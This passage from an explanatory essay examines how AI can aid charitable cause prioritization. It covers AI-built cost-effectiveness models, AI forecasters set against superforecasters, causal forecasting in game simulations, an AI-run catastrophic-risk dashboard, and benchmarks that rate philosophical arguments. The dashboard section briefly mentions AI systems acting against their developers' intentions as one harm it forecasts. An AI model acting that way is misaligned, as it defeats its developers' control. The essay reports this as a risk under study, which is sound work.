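So the model was about as good a second opinion as another expert, but experts don't agree much on these papers. The model's scores were higher, averaging 81 out of 100 against the experts' 74. It also pulled very high and very low ratings towards the middle, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding the best and worst papers. Its written criticisms covered nearly all the experts' shared concerns on some papers and missed key ones on others, according to a second AI model that compared the two. An AI evaluation costs a few dollars, so The Unjournal could afford one for every paper it considers and save the experts for those that matter most.

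### A small estimate, input by input

The donor's example assumed that a million dollars spent on a hen campaign averts a million hen-years of suffering. A real cost-effectiveness model would calculate that figure from its components. The values here are invented.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hens covered by the pledges the campaign wins | 800,000 | Company records |
| Share of those hens whose companies keep their pledges | 50% | Past compliance and a forecast |
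| Years by which the change comes sooner | 5 | A forecast |
| Reduction in suffering when a hen leaves a cage | 50% | Welfare studies and judgement |
| Chance that hens feel anything | 50% | Science and philosophy |
| Weight of a hen's suffering, if they do | 0.03 | A moral weight |

Multiplying the first four inputs gives one million hen-years. Applying the last two converts that to the equivalent of 15,000 human years, the same as for the nets.

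A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If companies keep their pledges for between 25% and 75% of the hens, the campaign is worth between 7,500 and 22,500 years, a threefold range. If the moral weight is between 0.003 and 0.3, the campaign is worth between 1,500 and 150,000 years, a hundredfold range. Better evidence on compliance would still help, because with only 25% compliance the donor would have to give hens a weight of at least 0.06 to prefer the campaign. A computer can calculate that threshold instantly, but the donor still has to decide whether a hen's suffering matters that much.

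The formula also assumes that the companies would have given up cages anyway five years later, a choice that doesn't appear in the table. If they would never have done so, the benefit would last as long as people farm hens, and adjusting the other inputs wouldn't account for that.

### Models written by AI

Squiggle AI, Ozzie Gooen's tool for automating decision analysis, writes estimates in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. A language model drafts the program, runs it and fixes it until it works, and can then revise the estimates and write an explanation. According to Gooen's *Introducing Squiggle AI*, each run took between 20 seconds and three minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.35. Gooen found that making a model with the tool took 10 to 30 minutes instead of two or three hours.

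That version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now far behind the best. Gooen had no formal measure of quality and warned that the estimates were often much too confident, left out important considerations, and could vary widely between runs. When a reader asked about a European rule that keeps caps attached to plastic bottles, two runs with background data estimated the cost at about €5.1 billion and the benefit at 30 to 3,000 years of healthy human life. Gooen thought this was reasonable as a first pass but distrusted the benefit figure, which the tool had guessed directly instead of modelling. Gooen called that figure wildly overconfident if it was supposed to include sea life. Protecting sea life was one of the reasons for the rule, so the benefit may have been both the most important input and the least carefully estimated.

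Health economists have carried out more formal tests. In 2026, Ganna, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find five inputs for an existing model of depression treatments (*Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation*). Two reviewers gave ChatGPT and Claude 10 out of 12 and Gemini 9, and each tool finished within ten minutes. The values were mostly sound. The tools lost points mainly because they didn't report uncertainty fully and their sources were sometimes hard to trace. The test shows that AI can fill in a good model, but it didn't test whether AI can design one, because the model's structure was fixed in advance.

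Henderson, Bilimoria and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Impact of Large Language Models* that a new cancer model took 68.5 hours of work with AI, compared with the usual 160. However, this was a single project at a consultancy, and they left accuracy to future research.

AI has also become better at checking models. In 2025 GiveWell found that the systems it tried couldn't handle its spreadsheets, where a single calculation can run across many linked sheets. By August 2026 it had trained an AI model that, with human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models that staff used to look for by hand. It reported less success using AI to criticize its research. The difference makes sense because a reviewer can quickly confirm that a formula refers to the wrong cell, but may need weeks to find out whether better housing explains part of the fall in malaria.

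### Structure and moral weights

Rethink Priorities' work shows how much can depend on choices that a literature review can't settle. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) explains how the organization's researchers compared bed nets with projects to prevent human extinction. Under one set of assumptions, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good, which leaves a 9% chance that the project makes things worse. Surveyed researchers typically say that an effective project lowers the risk of extinction by between 0.1 and 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. If only the next three generations are counted, nets are roughly as cost-effective as projects that achieve less than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, while projects that achieve much more than that are 10 to 50 times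 as cost-effective as nets.

The results vary far more when the model includes the long-run future. One version assumes that the risk of extinction and the value of each period stay constant. Another assumes that humanity is in an unusually dangerous time, after which the risk falls and value grows with the cube of time. The future is 110 million times as valuable in the second version as in the first. An AI system could write both versions and a hundred others in an afternoon. Evidence about past growth and disasters might make some of them less plausible, but it can't establish which one describes the next thousand years.

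For its Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities keeps its estimates of impact separate from moral weights. The model first fills in a grid of estimates for each fund, covering six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, and eight attitudes to risk. It then applies moral weights and compares causes, so researchers can try a different moral view without redoing the estimates. This separation would also let AI help update the grid as new evidence comes in, without influencing the moral weights.

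A tool's options can still limit which values people express. In the fund's donor quiz, the lowest nonzero weight for animals counts a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. One reader objected that weighting animals by neuron count would put a shrimp at about a millionth of a human, a thousand times less. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz is a simplification and that an advanced mode accepts other weights.

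It also confirmed that any weight meaningfully above zero on effects more than 500 years away gives funds that reduce catastrophic risks a very large score. To keep that weight from determining the whole list of grants, it divides confidence among 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight. Putting full confidence in one worldview could produce a very different list from the same grid.

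## Can AI forecast the events that priorities depend on?

Many numbers in a cost-effectiveness model are forecasts, such as the share of egg pledges that companies will keep or the chance of a pandemic. AI systems now forecast public events in the next few months about as well as the best human forecasters. But many of the events a donor cares about are much less likely or further off, or depend on what the donor does.

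### How to score a forecast

Researchers often score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a food company will stop buying caged eggs by December, and a 10% chance that a new pandemic will begin by then. If the company stops and no pandemic begins, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, their squares are 0.04 and 0.01, and the average is 0.025. Answering 50% to both questions would score 0.25.

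If the company had broken its pledge, the first forecaster would have scored 0.325 and lost to the person who answered 50%. That loss wouldn't show much about who forecasts better, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen a fifth of the time, so a fair comparison needs many questions. The score does reward honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% can expect to score 0.16 on that question by answering 80%, and a worse 0.20 by answering 100%.

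Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they are only useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions. The top forecasters' scores differ only slightly. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, lists a test in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) scored 0.111. That test used questions whose answers were already known, which can make an AI system look more accurate than it is if later news appears in its search results.

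### Inside an AI forecaster

The strongest systems are scaffolds around ordinary language models. The company Cassi AI built one of the best, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how it works. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and filters out irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

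The forecasting step can be simple. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs its own bots with a short prompt. The model has to state how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, then describe one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

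According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners of the platform's bot tournaments combine several forecasts, correct the result for past over- or underconfidence, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum probability. They also draw on more sources of research than other bots. A good scaffold has improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The probability limits protect a bot from a terrible score when it is confidently wrong, but a bot that never forecasts below 1% can't report a risk of one in 100,000.

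These forecasts are also cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast by FutureSearch's AI system of whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States will halve by 2040. The system used three sub-agents, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and people may not bother with a daily nasal spray. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040. FutureSearch's forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At that price, a donor could get separate forecasts for a hundred companies' egg pledges for $800, instead of assuming that half of all pledges will hold.

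### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and more often concern one-off events. Dataset questions may suit AI better, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before.

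In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to show that the superforecasters are better, but they don't prove that the systems are equally accurate, and the evidence for parity is weaker for xAI and Google DeepMind than for Cassi. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, and 17 submissions ranked above it in a preliminary ranking that used only dataset questions.

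Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected that the superforecasters had last taken part in July 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions, so its comparison depends on an estimate that it agrees gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The institute planned a new human round for fall 2026, which would update the human scores, but Good Judgment expects the same flaws if the design stays the same.

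Another worry is that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on market questions, and an earlier analysis found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good market is a sensible way to be accurate, but nobody runs a market on whether a particular grant will work, so a donor needs a system that can forecast without one.

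Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in every season of their contests. More recent results no longer provide that support. In each contest, ten professionals and the ten best bots forecast the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus takes each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions and awards points, where a score of zero means the teams did equally well.

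| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points a question had a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would nearly always finish at least that far apart by chance. The bots' small gain since spring could also be luck. The large change came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, for which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals of −28.63 to −11.41 and −4.87 to 2.37, respectively.

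Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Combining forecasts helps the bots. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But weak bots make a team worse, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he thinks that was probably true at the time. On 20 August 2026, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Forecasters on the site had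 earlier given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

### Would the grant change anything?

A donor can know how likely a pandemic is and still not know whether to pay for preparedness. The donor might naturally ask how likely an outbreak is if a grant goes ahead and how likely it is otherwise. The answers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, and they can mislead even when they are perfectly accurate.

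Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all years are dangerous because new viruses are spreading in animals. Donors notice and fund preparedness in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of calm ones. The funding cuts the chance of an outbreak by a quarter, from 20% to 15% in a dangerous year and from 4% to 3% in a calm one. Outbreaks still happen in 12.6% of years with funding, because most of those are dangerous, and in 7.2% of years without it, because most of those are calm. A donor who read forecasts of these rates as the effect of funding would wrongly conclude that funding causes outbreaks.

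The donor wants to know how funding preparedness would change the chance of an outbreak, whatever kind of year it was. The chance is 9% with the money and 12% without it. Statisticians write the conditional probability of Y given X as P(Y | X), and the probability of Y if somebody makes X happen as P(Y | do(X)). If X is funding and Y is an outbreak, P(Y | X) is 12.6% and P(Y | do(X)) is 9%.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives a political example. A bad economy in 2026 might help the Democrats win that year's election and then continue into 2027. The forecast "if the Democrats win, the economy will probably be bad" could then be correct even if their victory did the economy no harm. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that AI could avoid this problem by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024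 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for software. By comparing combinations that differ only in who wins, the forecaster could separate the effect of the election from the effects of the other variables. The method fails if the forecaster omits an important variable, and Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works.

FutureSearch offers a different approach for grantmaking. Its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* limits causal forecasts to decisions that one person will make soon, that are hard to reverse, and for which the forecaster has the full context. A forecaster who knows what the donor knows learns little about the world from the donor's choice. In the example, anyone who knew that the year was dangerous would compare 15% with 20% and see that the money helps. FutureSearch describes its forecaster as empirically validated, but it is selling the product.

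### Replaying history in Freeciv

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) describes forecasting tests built on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. The researchers stop a game between computer-controlled civilisations at turn 60 and write a report on each one's cities, technologies, money and wars. Language models read the report and forecast what will happen, and then the game continues. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and play on. This lets them run the same period with and without the change, which nobody can do with a real grant. They tried switching one civilisation to a republic and giving a civilisation 500 gold, but they describe these trials as demonstrations, not a full test of causal forecasting.

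In *ForecastBench-Sim*, a larger study published in November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from the same point. If a civilisation lost its capital in 300 of the replays, the true chance was about 30%, so they could compare a forecast with a probability instead of a single outcome. They asked 24 models for a forecast, told them one true fact about the later game and asked again.

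Models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time when a new fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. The new forecasts missed the true probability by the equivalent of about 34 percentage points, while forecasts that ignored the new fact and used the average for similar questions in other games missed by about 25.

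The November study tested causal forecasts with a disease simulator. Models read about an outbreak in a region of 5,000 simulated people and forecast how many more would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population got a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But when forecasting the outbreak without vaccination, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations applied to the same report. On a question like this, a donor would probably get a better answer by having the AI run the equations than by asking it for a forecast directly.

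These results probably understate what the best AI forecasters can do, because the researchers used the lowest reasoning settings where they could control them, and the models saw only a summary of each world. However, Alexander reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and that a better test was a few months away. The vaccine questions were also easier than most causal questions in philanthropy, because the effects of a vaccine are roughly known, while a donor often has to guess whether a policy institute will change anything.

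### Rare disasters and distant outcomes

The Brier score barely penalizes errors about small risks. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the expected penalty for the error is 0.009 squared, or about 0.00008. That is less than a thirtieth of the gap between the AI system's score of 0.108 and the superforecasters' 0.111. A system could overstate every small risk tenfold and still rank near the top, but that error would matter enormously to a donor choosing between pandemic preparedness and bed nets.

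Lee and colleagues tested forecasts of rare events separately, using a free version of the city-building game SimCity. They collected 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, many of them disasters, and scored the answers with a rule that penalizes errors on rare events more heavily. Every model overestimated the risks. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model scored better than a constant forecast of 5%, though more capable models exaggerated less. If the same bias appeared in forecasts of a real pandemic, even the best of these models would make preparedness look about three times as valuable as it is.

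Models made the opposite mistake about growth, underestimating how far things can grow. In Freeciv, they gave figures that outcomes should have exceeded only 25% of the time, but at 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time. Real measles cases in the United States between 1928 and 1962 also exceeded the models' figures too often, 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead. An AI forecaster might therefore exaggerate the chance of a pandemic and underestimate how many people it would infect. These errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because most of the expected harm may come from the few worst outbreaks.

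Better models alone may not fix this. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which also uses Freeciv, found that more capable models did worse on quantities that grow quickly but may suddenly collapse. A model that is good at spotting a trend can overestimate the chance that the trend will continue.

Errors also increase the further ahead an AI forecasts. In the June study by Lee and colleagues, the average error on numerical questions was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30. The real-world evidence covers only short periods. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, all resolved within about five months. Anyone who uses an AI forecast for 2050 assumes that skill over months carries over to decades, which nobody can check yet.

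Even people who trust AI forecasters can find it hard to accept their forecasts about events that priorities depend on. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten post, asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China are to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, with computer-based verification. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he hasn't given up on it. He thinks the question is too different from those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. He may be right, but donors could dismiss any unwelcome forecast this way, so it would be better to decide which kinds of question to trust an AI forecaster on before seeing its answers.

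### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with predictions by superforecasters, AI experts, AI company leaders, the public and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. The experts did better but still underestimated it. The company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd found that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18.

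The largest surprises were in mathematics. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them.

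Superforecasters also underestimated commercial growth. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often split the difference between the faster trend and the slower one before it. He also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so the later gains look much larger even if the pace hasn't changed. He believes he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

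The instruction in Metaculus's prompt to put extra weight on the status quo could cause the same kind of error. It is good advice for forecasting most elections and wars, but bad advice for forecasting AI, which changes every few months. A developer could tell the system to expect faster progress in AI, but that would make its forecasts worse if progress slowed.

Underestimating the speed of AI progress affects more than AI safety grants. That speed also affects how long present-day problems will last, how dangerous engineered viruses become and when better research tools will arrive. A forecaster that underestimates it can therefore distort the comparison between bed nets, hen welfare and pandemic prevention, even if it is excellent on each of those subjects.

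### Automated estimates of catastrophic risk

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models estimate the chance of global catastrophes. It uses four leading models, chosen by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard publishes the median of the four models' estimates, so one extreme answer has little effect.

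AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, counting illness and economic damage as well as deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares its first results with estimates from a panel of human experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

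| Event | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

How much the gap between the AI and human forecasts matters to a donor depends on the decision. In Rethink Priorities' model, which discounts the value of bed nets for the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, it hardly matters whether that chance is 0.47% or 0.3%. But if the value of AI safety work is proportional to the risk by 2050, that work looks three times as valuable under the AI figure as under the human one.

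The models may be exaggerating a rare event, as they did in the city-building game, but the experts may also be underestimating how fast AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that when experts assumed rapid AI progress by 2030, their median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10%. That is twice their estimate without that assumption and much closer to AIRO's, so part of the disagreement could be about how fast AI will progress rather than how dangerous it would be.

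Human experts have also made conditional estimates for pandemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The figure rose to 1.5% assuming language models gain certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A donor who believes AI has already reached that level should use the second figure, which makes preventing such epidemics look five times as urgent.

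AIRO also asks each model how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. When the models assumed that the best AI system in March 2027 would score at the high end of their predictions, their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This is a conditional forecast, so it doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same proportion. For example, companies might spend less on safety in the worlds where AI advances fastest, which could account for some of the increase.

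The models also disagreed considerably, which the median doesn't show. For 2050, Opus 5 gave a 1.5% chance of an AI catastrophe and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Since the median was 6%, the other two models must each have given at least about 4.5%. A donor who consulted only Opus 5 would have gotten a lower estimate than the human experts' 2%.

Agreement between models wouldn't show that their forecasts are accurate either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 models whose average answer was 10.2%, with 90% of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree far more, and newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did. Models that learned from much the same text may be repeating a commonly mentioned number, in which case 241 similar answers are hardly better evidence than one. The survey's question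 also differs from AIRO's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

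## Can AI tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones?

We can eventually check most forecasts against what happened, but we have no such check for conceptual questions, such as whether a donor should mind a 50% chance of helping nobody. One way to test AI systems on these questions is to have the systems judge arguments instead of conclusions, and compare their judgements with those of human experts.

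### Agreeing about an objection

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea using utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Suppose Alice defends the theory and Bob raises two objections. The first is that consequences aren't all that matters. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push somebody in front of it to save the same five. The second is that utilitarianism breaks down if the universe contains infinitely many people, because helping one more person doesn't change an infinite total.

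People who disagree about utilitarianism could still agree on a lot about these two objections. Both are reasonable if Alice hasn't already answered them. The trolley objection is more central to the theory than the infinity objection, but it will always depend on intuition and is easier to dispute. The infinity objection would hardly matter if Alice had said she was only talking about finite worlds.

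Cooper and colleagues therefore think that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when the judge knows what people have already said on the subject. They also think that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions. They point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. But philosophers can agree that an argument is important and disagree about whether it works, so the claim that arguments are easier to judge needs a direct test.

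Another approach is to test whether a model can reason from a moral principle, regardless of its own values. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve leading models could pick out what matters in a situation, apply a principle to it and set out the steps to a verdict. They built this test because most evaluations of moral reasoning only measure whether a model's answers match human attitudes.

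### How experts rate an objection

The largest test of this kind is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), by Oesterheld's team at Redwood Research. It has 560 texts that each defend a position, 1,461 objections to them and 2,140 expert ratings of those objections. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and risks from AI. In the smaller 2025 version, the positions came from sources such as books, blogs and volunteers' philosophy coursework, and language models wrote about half of the objections. The team chose some of the objections because the best AI judges disagreed about them, which makes the test harder.

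An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate an objection to a short text, giving seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection succeeds against those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the objection states is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it means |
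| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the objection is, all things considered |

The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position the objection refutes. Suppose somebody argues that a pandemic this decade is 75% likely because a laboratory accident and a virus from animals each have an independent 50% chance of causing one. If laboratory accidents were harmless, the total would fall by a third, from 75% to 50%, so an objection to the laboratory claim alone has a centrality of about a third. If the objection makes that claim only half as believable, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. The expert can then adjust the score for insight, clarity and mistakes.

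Under other rules, saying that most philosophers reject a view gets no credit unless the objection also includes a reason to reject it. Saying that a policy might have downsides also gets no credit, since anyone who proposed the policy would already know that. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers an objection's correctness but usually not its strength. An objection scores very low if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position.

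To test a model, researchers have it rate the same objections. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Redwood estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because expert ratings are noisy. The score measures only whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it doesn't reflect some errors. A model that rated every objection 0.1 too high would lose no points, but a donor who trusted its ratings would take weak objections too seriously.

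### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no claim about what ought to be the case follows purely from facts about what is the case. One text in LMCA offers a counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like plain facts, yet the moral conclusion follows from them.

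The premise about Bertie and Madeline contains the word "ought", but this is a weak objection to the argument because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Somebody who wants Bertie to stay single can accept that report, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. A better objection is that "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" is partly a moral claim. For the argument to work, it has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it.

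Three experts rated both objections.

| Score | "The premise about Bertie contains an ought" | "The premise about her beliefs is a moral claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both objections are fully central, because the counterexample fails if either premise is a moral claim in disguise. They differ only in whether they succeed. The bad objection is also perfectly clear and concise, so a judge who went by presentation would miss the problem. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. The model noticed that the premise describes a belief but still concluded that it contained a hidden moral claim. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure for models of that time, which often reached the wrong answer without thinking much.

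A stubborn defender could dispute even the good objection by replying that calling somebody's beliefs true is just a description, whatever the beliefs are about. The raters judged that this reply fails, and they are probably right, but a score of 1 is still their judgement rather than a proof.

Many objections fall somewhere between these two. Another text praises approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees them from voting tactically. One objection is that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally, and is sure the third will lose, should vote only for her favourite. One expert gave this objection 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while another gave it 0.5 and 0.55. Multiplying each pair gives similar results, 0.32 and 0.28, and all four experts who rated the objection gave it between 0.27 and 0.35 overall. Redwood's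 team doesn't try to settle such differences, because it is often unclear whether an objection does a lot of damage to a minor claim or a little damage to a major one.

### Probabilities that can't all be right

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, without relying on experts' views about the topic. Researchers put each question to a separate instance of the model. Suppose one instance gives a 50% chance that hens can suffer, and another gives a 60% chance that hens can suffer and that their suffering matters morally. These estimates can't both be right, because the second claim can only be true if the first is.

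Someone who acted on both figures could lose money for certain. They would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the longer claim is true, and sell a ticket for $50 that is worth $100 if the shorter claim is true, leaving them $10 down. If both claims are true, they collect $100 on the first ticket and pay out $100 on the second. If only the shorter claim is true, they pay out $100 and collect nothing. If neither is true, neither ticket pays anything. They therefore lose at least $10 in every case. A donor has a similar problem, since the weight they give hens would depend on which question they happened to ask.

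Language models generated nearly 14,000 of these tests, of 18 types. After software filtered them, researchers checked and approved 567 by hand. In some tests, the model states preferences instead of probabilities. A model that preferred nets to hen campaigns, hen campaigns to pandemic grants, and pandemic grants to nets would give a donor no usable ranking.

If a model fails these consistency tests on some topic, people have good reason not to trust its reasoning there. Passing is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is good, because a model could be perfectly consistent while being certain that hens feel nothing, or that they suffer more than people do. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) reports little correlation between consistency and accuracy in the models of the time. Those models are long out of date, and the study mostly tested whether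 they gave equivalent answers to reworded questions, but it is still true that a model can be consistent and wrong.

A model can also give consistent numbers while shifting what it means by a word. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking for this by comparing how a model uses a concept when writing an answer with how it uses it when evaluating one. In cause prioritization, a word like "suffering" might mean a reaction to injury in one step of an argument and a conscious feeling in the next.

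### Choosing when a copy is choosing too

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is a set of multiple-choice questions about situations in which one agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. An AI system could easily face such situations, because many copies of it may be running at once.

In an invented case of the right form, two copies of a model raise money for different charities, each aiming to get as much as possible for its own. Each can either keep $100 for its own charity or have $300 sent to the other's. They can't communicate, but there is a 90% chance that they will make the same choice.

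Causal decision theory recommends the option with the best effects. Neither copy can affect what the other does, and keeping always brings in an extra $100, so the theory recommends keeping. Evidential decision theory recommends the option that the agent would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If a copy gives, there is a 90% chance that its twin gives too, so it can expect 90% of $300, or $270. If it keeps, it gets $100 plus a 10% chance of $300, or $130 on average. So this theory recommends giving. It would recommend keeping if the chance of a matching choice fell below two-thirds, where both options are worth $200.

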